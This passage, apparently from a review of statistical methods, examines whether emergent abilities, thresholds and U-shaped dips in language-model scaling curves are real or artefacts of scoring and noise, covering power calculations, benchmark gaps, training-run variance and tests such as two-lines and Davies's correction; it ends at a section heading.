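Changing the scoring rule also changes what the benchmark measures. Someone who wants working code does not care how close a failed program came. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore kept the strict rule and measured very low success rates by sampling many answers. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to each question until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 samples.

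Multiplying the token probabilities of a known correct answer would take less computation, but it usually gives the wrong probability that the model answers correctly. Many programs can solve the same problem, and a model can produce even the string "123" from several token sequences.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula for accuracy given above to the models up to 1.5 billion and predicted the score of the largest. One version fitted a single curve to the whole test, and the other fitted a separate curve to each question, with help from the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare:

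| Test | Measured | Predicted from whole test | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the first prediction in the last column, which missed by only 0.05% of the measured value. Each question's score is based on one or two successes, so the measured value is uncertain by more than 0.05%, and the close match must be partly luck. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, the same method missed by 19%. Even so, these predictions are strong evidence of steady progress below the level that ordinary tests can detect. For example, a model with the measured Emoji Movie score would get zero about 77% of the time if it answered 100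 questions once each.

The estimates for hard questions are probably too high. When r is 1, a lucky early success makes 1/K very large. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, and averaging over many questions does not remove the error. Setting r to 2 reduces the average to about 0.2%. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) is correct on average for any r of at least 2, so it is a better choice for comparing very weak models.

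Not every curve followed the formula. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight BIG-bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples, using 20 questions from each. On five tasks, performance grew faster and faster compared with the formula, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so the left end of the curve is unknown.

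Compounding cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a multi-step task follows the formula, progress on the whole task can only keep to the formula or slow down relative to it, because the slowest-improving steps eventually limit it. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, with the fastest-improving one taking over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fits better, but it has more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of the explanation superficial.

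### Multiple-choice tests and the guessing level

PassUntil works only on tests where guessing scores zero. On a test with four options, a guess passes one time in four, so repeated sampling can't measure what a weak model knows. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. If it knows 2% of the answers, it would score 26.5%, only about one standard error above chance on 1,000 questions.

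Researchers can look at the model's probabilities instead. The Brier score compares the probability the model gives each option with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, then adds up the squared differences, so lower is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to Google's LaMDA models on tasks with apparent thresholds, the thresholds disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Both are guessing, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

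Du and colleagues guess that the scores in the four LaMDA plots were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than chance, and the gradual improvement among the smaller models would mean only that they spread their probability more evenly. But the evidence for a threshold in each plot would then come from a single model.

They also object to studies that track only the perplexity of the correct option, which falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. The wrong options may become more probable at the same time, so accuracy may not improve.

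Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. They measured the correlation between score and training compute for each question. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option. When they divided that option's probability by the total for all the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Using the Brier score did not bring that share back up, and using accuracy lowered it further.

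A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. If the correct option has a 40% probability, the model answers correctly when the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them has 60%. The smooth curve for the correct option leaves out how probability is split among the wrong ones, which weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous scores make performance predictable.

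Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. On eight of 12 benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also scored MMLU and C-Eval using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, and on both measures the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold.

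Question-sampling noise can't account for the flat stretch on MMLU, because the test's standard error is only 0.37 points and a real gain of 1.5 points would be visible. An unlucky training run probably isn't the cause either, since three models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss. The flat stretch on GSM8K could still be unmeasured progress, because the test has only 1,319 questions, which need multi-step answers, and Du and colleagues did not try a continuous score on it. Another 28 models, none larger than 6 billion parameters, stayed near chance on all four tests, which confirms the flat stretch but not the improvement after it.

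The result is also weaker than the word "emergent" suggests. Once the loss fell below 2.2, the scores climbed gradually, which makes a bend in the curve rather than a jump. The flat stretch on MMLU may also be partly due to the format, since the models that Madaan and colleagues trained did much better when they did not have to pick a letter. A model may therefore be able to answer many of the questions before it can score above chance at picking letters.

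### Tasks that need many correct steps

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts that compounding can turn steady progress into a sharp rise but denies that every such rise is an illusion. He compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are like the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin the result. Small gains per step can therefore take a model from nearly useless to dependable for someone who needs the finished result. On a task with 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 8% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%, and at 99.9% in 95%.

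Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. In that case they have no smoother score to use, and they can't predict which new tasks a model can do, even from an accurate forecast of its loss.

This argument concerns usefulness and forecasting, and it is compatible with the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues. It has no bearing on how noisy any published curve is. A threshold of this kind also does not indicate a sudden change inside the model. Its position depends on the task's length, so a ten-step version would become reliable at a smaller scale than the 50-step one.

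Even a continuous score can jump. Barak cites earlier experiments in which he and others trained networks to compute parity, that is, whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly. Only the network's weights on the relevant bits showed more gradual progress.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* responds to Schaeffer and colleagues by reporting simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. That makes a cutoff in the scoring rule an unlikely cause. But all the measures describe text from the same model, so they aren't independent confirmations. Zhao and colleagues offer stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They found clusters among training runs, and the clusters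 persisted when they measured loss.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) defends emergence on philosophical grounds. Havlík argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because a network's abilities arise from the interaction of many simple parts and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. That could be true even of an ability that improves smoothly, so it doesn't support any particular threshold.

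Zhao's monograph proposes checks that draw on both sides of the dispute. Before claiming emergence, a researcher should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look for internal changes that precede the jump. A jump that passes all these checks is unlikely to come from the scoring rule. It could still come from a lucky training run, because rescoring the same model doesn't remove training-run noise.

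## How much measurement does it take to see a real dip or threshold?

Noise can hide a real dip as easily as it can produce a false one. Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many questions it needs for a good chance of detecting a true accuracy drop of size d between two neighbouring model sizes.

### The number of questions

At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drop were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured drop would be too small to be significant half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true drop has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. The true drop d must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors of the difference.

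When both models score near p on n questions each, and their scores on the same questions have correlation r, that standard error is √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/d²,

where 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. Near 50% accuracy, this works out as follows:

| True drop | Questions per model, independent samples | Same questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,240 | 19,620 |
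| 2 points | 9,810 | 4,910 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 10 points | 392 | 196 |
| 20 points | 98 | 49 |

A correlation of 0.5 near 50% accuracy means the two models disagree on about a quarter of the questions. If they disagree on a tenth, about 300 questions are enough to detect a 5-point drop.

Even a very long benchmark can miss a small gap between models. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, and the two weakest scored about 70%, 1.3 points apart. An unpaired statistical test had only a 66% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, before any correction for the other 35 pairwise comparisons.

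Miller gives a version of the formula that separates the two kinds of noise in a score:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d².

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' average scores. The other terms are each model's answer noise divided by the number of answers it gives per question. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with no answer noise takes 969 questions, but he uses ω² = 1/9, the result of his arithmetic error. The correct value, 1/12, gives 727.

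He also finds that, on a test of 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7, because the noise from sampling the questions would remain.

Showing a dip takes more evidence than showing a drop because the score also has to recover. Suppose accuracy falls by 5 points and then rises by 5, and the test for each change has 80% power. Both changes will be significant only about 69% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes a quarter more questions, or about 1,960 per model with independent samples. Searching for the dip also takes more questions. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, detecting a single 5-point drop takes about 2,660 questions per model instead of 1,570.

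Related questions multiply the number of questions needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor introduced above for groups of m questions. With ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, the requirement rises from 1,570 independent questions to about 12,000 related ones. Qiu found that researchers can estimate this effect before running a test. Using results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, he predicted how much grouping would widen the spread of scores to within 3% for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. He estimates that 40 tasks from two repositories are about as informative as 26 random ones.

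### The smallest gap a short test can confirm

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for short benchmarks. The exact test for paired results uses only the questions on which two models disagree and treats each as a coin toss. If the same model is right in all m disagreements, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m. Five disagreements give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) conclude in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the smallest gap such a test can confirm on n questions is 6/n.

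That minimum applies only when all the disagreements go the same way. With 12 disagreements, the split must be at least 10 to 2, a gap of eight questions. With 20, it must be at least 15 to 5, a gap of ten.

Srinivasan and Menzies compared software-engineering agents, which are language models equipped with tools for editing and testing code, and also looked at agents for other tasks. They simulated how large a true gap would have to be for 80% power, using the patterns of disagreement they observed:

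| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that can be significant (points) | True gap for 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart, less than the 18.2 points needed for significance, so no comparison could have been significant. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 40% of the 561 pairs of agents were statistically indistinguishable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With a Bonferroni correction for all 561 pairs, a significant difference would require two agents to disagree on at least 15 tasks, all in favor of the same agent, which is a gap of 31 points.

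A scaling plot based on such a benchmark can show a large threshold but not a dip of 5 or 10 points. Even in the most favourable case, a 5-point gap can't be significant on fewer than 120 questions.

### Dips between the tested sizes

A longer test doesn't help if no tested model lies inside the dip. Suppose neighbouring sizes differ by a factor s, and a dip spans a factor w, with its position equally likely to be anywhere on the logarithmic axis. If w is smaller than s, the probability that the dip contains a tested model is

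log w/log s.

If the tested model sizes are a factor of 8 apart and a dip spans a factor of 3, the chance that one of those sizes falls inside the dip is log 3/log 8, or 53%. Nearly half of such dips would not appear in the plot, however many questions the models answered.

A tested model near the edge of the dip will also show less than its full depth. If the dip deepens steadily towards its centre, only models in the middle half of its width show at least half the depth:

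| Factor between sizes | A model lies in the dip | A model shows at least half the depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 79% | 40% |
| 8 | 53% | 26% |
| 16 | 40% | 20% |

The two largest GPT-3 models in the three-digit addition example have 13 and 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 13 apart. A dip of the same width between them would have had a 42% chance of containing a model.

Thresholds are harder to miss than dips, because the score stays high after the rise. But wide spacing between model sizes hides how sharp the rise is. If one model scores 10% and another, eight times as large, scores 90%, the score could have risen over a 10% increase in size or over the whole interval.

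Spacing also affects how to use a limited number of training runs. Suppose a team can train 12 models over a 512-fold range of sizes. Three runs at each of four sizes would leave a factor of 8 between sizes, so a dip spanning a factor of 3 would contain no runs 47% of the time and three runs otherwise. Twelve different sizes would be a factor of 1.76 apart, and the dip would always contain at least one model and usually two. However, the team couldn't directly measure the noise between training runs and might mistake one bad run for a dip. The two designs also require different amounts of compute, since larger models take more to train.

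Pooling existing models is a cheaper way to add points along the scale axis. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* plots 56 models against training compute. But the models come from different developers, so differences in data and design add scatter that a single model family would not have.

### Difficulties that the test does not cover

A benchmark can also have gaps in difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place each question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A model has some success rate at every difficulty, but the benchmark measures it only where there are questions. The researchers call the widest stretch without questions the maximum gap.

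They then consider an improvement of at least some fixed amount over a range of difficulties of width w. If w is no larger than the maximum gap, no test has worst-case power above its false-positive rate. A test at the 5% level therefore has at most 5% power in the worst case, no matter how many times the models answer each question. If w is larger than the maximum gap, worst-case power approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

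To prove the negative half, Sun and colleagues place the improvement inside the gap. The old and new models then have the same success rate on each question, so their answers follow the same distribution and no analysis of those answers can tell the models apart. The positive half holds because an improvement wider than the gap must cover at least one question, and enough repeated answers to that question will reveal the change. Swapping the two models turns an improvement into a decline, so the theorem also applies to dips.

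Sun and colleagues estimated the maximum gap for 25 benchmarks. It was 0.179 on AIME24 (30 mathematics problems), 0.165 on HumanEval (164 programming problems), 0.149 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 0.027 on ZebraLogic (1,000 logic puzzles). Benchmarks with more questions usually have smaller gaps, but HumanEval's gap is nearly as large as AIME24's even though HumanEval has more than five times as many problems.

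The theorem describes a worst case, and real changes in ability probably don't stop exactly where the questions do. Sun and colleagues' own measure of difficulty makes such a case look unlikely. They assume that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Under this formula, a more able model does better at every difficulty, so an improvement confined to one range of difficulty could not occur. The formula is only an approximation, but a change that also affects neighbouring difficulties would show up weakly in the score. The scale also starts at each benchmark's easiest question, so it doesn't show when a benchmark lacks easier questions, which can leave small models stuck at zero.

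New questions can fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, which repeated answers to the existing questions can't do. Sun and colleagues expanded AIME24 from 30 to 50 problems by having a language model rewrite existing problems to fit the missing difficulty levels and having people check the results.

### Dips that disappear in an average

Many scaling plots show an average over several tasks, which can hide a dip in one of them. If three models of increasing size score 50, 40 and 50 on one task and 50, 60 and 50 on another, the average is 50 at every size.

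A dip on one task can vanish from the benchmark average even if no other task has the opposite shape. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks of 500 questions each. Between two model sizes, accuracy falls by 10 points on one task and rises by 1 point on each of the others. The average then rises by 0.45 points. If accuracy is near 50% and errors are independent, a significance test on the affected task alone would detect the fall almost 90% of the time. If the researcher doesn't know which task to look at and corrects for testing all 20, the chance is a little over half.

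*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports a possible real dip. It divides MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and measures performance as the correct option's share of the probability on the listed options. As compute grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The early changes roughly offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups improved. The paper attributes the early fall on hard questions to misleading features such as negation. On a question about where heat doesn't flow, smaller models on average gave the correct option 18%, the lowest probability of the four, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't".

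The grouping may account for part of this pattern. The paper ranks questions by the average performance of the models below the threshold, then includes the same models in the curves. Some questions therefore count as hard partly because those models were unlucky on them, and larger models would tend to do better on these questions even if they were no more able. The same effect would make larger models do worse on the easy questions, so it can't explain why they did better there.

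### More questions or more training runs?

A training run adds its own error to a score. If the true accuracies of repeated runs have a standard deviation τ, and R runs at one size answer the same n questions, the total error of their average is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n + τ²/R).

This treats the error from the questions as common to all the runs. If some of it differs between runs, averaging will reduce it and the true error will be smaller. With τ at 1 point and accuracy near 50%, the formula gives these errors in points:

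| Design | Starting with 100 questions | Starting with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5.1 | 1.22 |
| Four times the questions, one run | 2.7 | 1.06 |
| The original questions, four runs | 5.0 | 0.87 |

On the short test, almost all the benefit comes from adding questions. With 5,000 questions, training-run noise is already the larger part of the error, and four runs reduce the error more than unlimited questions with one run, which would leave an error of 1 point. If the errors at two sizes are independent, the difference between their scores has an error √2 times as large. With one run per size and unlimited questions, the smallest drop detectable with 80% power would still be 4 points.

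With a fixed number of answers, it is usually better to ask more questions than to repeat the same ones. If a model gives N answers in total, K for each question, the variance of its score is (K·Var(x) + E[σ²])/N in the notation above. This variance is smallest when K is 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that divided the same budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats. Repeating questions makes more sense when the researcher has used every available question.

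Repeated training is expensive, so researchers often do fewer runs for larger models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five runs per size for one set of models up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three at 163 and 431 million. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon in comparisons of models with billions of parameters. It uses three runs for most of its own comparisons, with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters.

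With three runs per group, a test that uses only the ranking of the results can't give a p-value below 0.10, a limit like that of the exact paired test. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses such a test to compare two training methods with three runs each. There are 20 ways to assign the six ranks to two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20. The paper's results reached that minimum. A t-test on the same results gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, but it assumes roughly normal variation, which is wrong for bimodal outcomes. With four runs per group, the ranking test can give a p-value as low as 0.03.

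Even three runs can show that an apparent trend isn't real. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 2,000 to 3,000 examples and tested on 1,000 questions. With one seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, which looked like steady improvement. The average of three new seeds stayed between 0.040 and 0.041.

To plan the number of runs, a researcher needs an estimate of τ at the sizes in question. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculated that 80% power to detect a given difference in a fairness measure for speech models would require five runs with 460 hours of speech, but only one with 960 hours. These estimates are based on only six runs, and the paper describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

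### When a study finds no dip

Suppose accuracy really drops by 5 points, from about 50%, between two model sizes, and a team tests each model on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is 7.1 points and the power is about 11%, so the team will miss the drop 89% of the time. If there were no drop, it would get a non-significant result 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought a 5-point drop and no change were equally likely should therefore still give the drop a 48% probability after a non-significant result. With 1,570 questions per model, the same result would lower that probability to 17%.

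Significant results are also less trustworthy when a study has low power, and *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) makes this point about machine translation. With 100 questions, only a measured difference of about 14 points or more is significant, so any team that detects the 5-point drop will report it as about 2.8 times its true size or more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real 5-point drop and the rest involve no change. At 11% power, about 11 of the real drops and 45 of the other comparisons would give significant results, so about four in five significant results would be false. At 80% power, 36% would be false.

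To support a claim that a curve is smooth, a study has to rule out changes large enough to matter. One way is to check that the whole confidence interval for each difference lies within a chosen range. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found that only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% interval within 10 points of zero, far fewer than the 40% that were statistically indistinguishable. Near 50% accuracy, a study needs about 1,710 questions per model for an 80% chance of getting a 90% interval within 5 points of zero, even if the models are equally good and training-run noise is negligible.

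*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports a negative result by giving the largest improvement in loss consistent with its data. For one version of its method, this limit is 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, 0.0023 at 1.3 billion and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion. A scaling study could likewise report the deepest dip consistent with its data between each pair of tested sizes, although that limit would not apply to dips at sizes it did not test.

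## Which tests separate a real change of shape from noise?

Showing that a curve is U-shaped requires evidence that the score falls up to some model size and evidence that it rises after that. Evidence of only the rise could just as well indicate a threshold, and evidence of only the fall could indicate inverse scaling.

Suppose three models of increasing size get 150, 138 and 165 answers right out of 300, each on its own sample of questions, for scores of 50%, 46% and 55%. The 9-point rise from the second model to the third is 2.2 standard errors, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.013. The 4-point fall from the first to the second is only one standard error, with a p-value of 0.16. These scores are good evidence that the third model is better than the second, but poor evidence of a U-shaped curve.

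The p-value for the whole U is the larger of the two, 0.16. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because both have to succeed. If there is no U, at least one half of the claim is false, and that half passes a test at the 5% level at most 5% of the time. When both halves are false, both tests succeed even less often, only 1.2% of the time for three equally good models.

It is better to compare the lowest point with the two ends of the curve than with its neighbours. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, points out that a real U is nearly flat around its turning point, so comparisons between adjacent groups there have little power.

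### Fitting a quadratic

Researchers in other fields usually look for a U by fitting a quadratic,

y = a + bx + cx²,

and checking that c is significant and that the turning point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, argue that this is the wrong test. A curve that only rises, but rises more and more slowly, also gives a significant c, and the fitted turning point can fall just inside the data by chance. Their test uses the slope of the fitted curve, b + 2cx, at both ends of the range. For a U, the slope must be significantly negative at the left end and significantly positive at the right. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the turning point to lie entirely within the range.

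The working-paper version, Lind and Mehlum (2007), applies the test to 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The economist Simon Kuznets had proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. In the quadratic fit, b and c are 2.77 and 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the rich end is only 1.85, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The test still supports an inverted U, but less strongly than the usual method suggests.

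Lind and Mehlum's test still depends on the true curve being a quadratic, and scaling curves often aren't. Suppose the true scores of six models are 25, 50, 60, 64, 66 and 67, so each model is better than the one before. The best-fitting quadratic gives 27.6, 45.9, 58.8, 66.3, 68.4 and 65.0. It bends down at the end because a quadratic that follows the steep early climb cannot level off. If each model answered 1,000 separate questions, and the analyst used the sampling error from the questions, the downward slope at the last size would be more than four standard errors from zero. The test would confirm an inverted U that does not exist, and a longer benchmark would make the false result more significant.

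Simulations in *Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) showed that quadratic regression can very often report a U-shape where none exists. For some data from the curve y = log(x), which always rises, it did so every time. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), an earlier summary of the work, notes that Lind and Mehlum's version has the same problem, and that a quadratic can also miss a real U, even with unlimited data.

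A recent study of 188 pairs of creative workers and supervisors reported an inverted U between how much the workers used AI and how creative their supervisors thought they were, based on a significant squared term. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data and found that the apparent decline among the heaviest users came from a steep rise among the lightest users, who made up 38% of the sample. When he left out the lightest users, the decline disappeared, although the data on heavy users had not changed.

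### The two-lines test

Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The data count as U-shaped only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant on its own. The true curve does not have to be straight on either side, since each line only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. For the same reason, the lines must not be forced to meet. Joining them lets a steep slope on one side distort the other, which can produce many false Us.

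The method needs a rule for where to divide the data. Simonsohn and Leif Nelson first used the quadratic's turning point, in a version on the blog Data Colada, but Simonsohn later found this the least powerful of the rules he compared. The published version uses what he calls the Robin Hood procedure, which starts from the highest or lowest point of a flexible smooth curve and then moves the division to give the weaker line more support and the stronger one less.

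The test has needed one correction, after Yair Heller found an example with a false-positive rate of about 20%. The data in that example were noisier on the flat side of the curve than on the other, and using standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem. Scaling plots need these standard errors too, because question-sampling noise and training-run noise both vary with model size.

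The two-lines test suits plots with dozens of models, such as the pooled plot of 56 models described earlier. With five model sizes, one of the lines would be fitted to only two points, leaving no scatter from which to estimate its error. For curves with so few points, comparing the turning point directly with the two ends is more useful.

Kostyshak's test also avoids the quadratic. He fits a smooth curve and increases the smoothing until the curve has no peaks and at most one valley. If this takes much more smoothing than it does in artificial data generated from a curve of that shape, the true curve probably has extra bends. Steadily rising or falling curves can also pass the test, so passing does not prove that the curve is U-shaped.

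### A turning point chosen from the data

With three model sizes, only the middle one can be the bottom of a U. When there are more sizes, researchers usually take the one with the lowest score as the turning point. That score is likely to be low partly by chance, which makes the later rise look larger than it is.

A test for a U-shaped curve gives more false positives if the researcher picks the low point after seeing the results. Suppose the smallest of six models is clearly the best and the other five are equally good, so the true curve falls and then stays flat. A one-sided test for a rise from one of the four middle sizes to the largest model gives a false positive 5% of the time if she chooses the middle size in advance, but 14% of the time if she picks the lowest-scoring of the four afterwards, assuming independent errors of equal size.

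She can fix this with a Bonferroni correction for the four possible turning points, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. She can also choose the turning point using half the questions and test it on the other half. Or she can simulate many sets of scores with no underlying U, use the lowest middle score in each as the turning point, and count how often the test still finds a U. If she searched several benchmarks, she also needs to correct for those multiple comparisons.

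### Testing for a dip of any kind

A researcher may only want to know whether the score ever really falls as models grow, rather than whether it follows a U. The null model is then any curve that never falls, and the first step is to find the one that fits best. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the researcher replaces both with their combined average, repeating this until no falls remain.

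In the example above, the second model scored lower than the first. Together they got 288 of 600 answers right, so the best non-decreasing curve is 48%, 48% and 55%. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the observed scores fit the data than this curve does:

G = 2 Σ [k ln(p̂/q) + (n − k) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))].

For each model, k is the number of correct answers out of n, p̂ is the observed score and q is the score on the fitted curve. The first two models contribute about 0.48 each and the third contributes nothing, so G is 0.96.

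To judge whether 0.96 is large, compare it with what three equally good models would produce. Among non-decreasing curves, a completely flat one gives false dips most often, so this is the cautious choice. With independent samples of equal size, the three scores from a flat curve are already in rising order one time in six, and G is zero. Half the time the averaging leaves two separate levels, and G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. One time in three it leaves a single level, and the distribution has two degrees of freedom. The p-value is therefore

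½ P(χ²₁ ≥ 0.96) + ⅓ P(χ²₂ ≥ 0.96) = 0.163 + 0.206 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of flat curves would show a dip at least this convincing by chance. The p-value is higher than the 0.16 for the fall alone because this test counts a fall anywhere on the curve. The second model would have to score about 9 points lower than the first, instead of 4, for the p-value to be below 0.05.

### When every model answers the same questions

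The calculation assumed separate samples of questions, whereas most scaling plots use a single benchmark. Resampling whole questions takes the shared errors into account. The researcher needs a table with one row per question and one column per model, showing who got what right, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 300 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep the three models' results on a question together.
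2. Calculate the three scores in this new sample and subtract the original ones. The differences are one example of question-sampling noise, including whatever part the models share.
3. Add the differences to a flat curve, find the best non-decreasing curve for the result and sum the squared distances between the two.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the sum is at least as large as it is for the real scores.

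If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, each draw should take a whole group.

The result can differ greatly from 0.37. Suppose the first two models disagree on only 30 of the 300 questions, with the first right on 21 and the second on nine. The standard error of the fall is then 1.8 points instead of 4.1. The p-value for a dip is about 0.04 if the other pairs of models agree about as closely, and about 0.25 if each pair disagrees on about 90 questions.

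### Does the curve break or bend?

A claim of a threshold needs a different comparison. One way to express a sudden change is a broken line,

y = a + bx + c·max(0, x − t),

where x is the logarithm of scale. The slope is b before the break point t and b + c after it. The natural rival is a smooth S-curve,

y = L + (H − L)/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))),

which climbs from a low level L to a high level H, with its midpoint at m and a steepness of k. Comparing the broken line only with a straight line would be too easy a test, because nearly any curved data would favour the break.

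The usual chi-square test is unreliable even for comparing a broken line with a straight one. Normally, when a simple model is a special case of a richer one, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution if the simple model is true. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) gives the conditions for this: there must be enough data, and the parameter values that reduce the richer model to the simpler one must all be defined and not lie at the edge of their allowed range. A broken line becomes straight when c is zero, but the break point t then has no effect and therefore no defined value. The fit can put the break wherever the noise looks most like one.

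The statistician Robert Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews his results, which physicists use to search for particles of unknown mass. In one of Davies's examples, a test for a change of slope in a regression gave false positives 20.8% of the time instead of 5% because it did not account for the search for the break.

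His correction uses the test statistic at every possible break point. Let M be its highest value, in standard errors, and V the total distance it moves up and down as the break point slides along the axis. Then

p ≈ Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π),

where Φ(−M) is the p-value that would apply if the break point had been known in advance. With an M of 2.5 and a V of 3, that p-value is 0.006 and the corrected one is 0.033. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) uses the method to test for a break in the relation between the brightness of pulsating stars and their period. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the results to linear models in which the size of the noise is unknown. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived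 tests for the same kind of problem that have the best average power in large samples.

None of this settles the choice between a broken line and an S-curve, because neither is a special case of the other. Simulation is the practical way to choose between them.

### Simulating from the smooth curve

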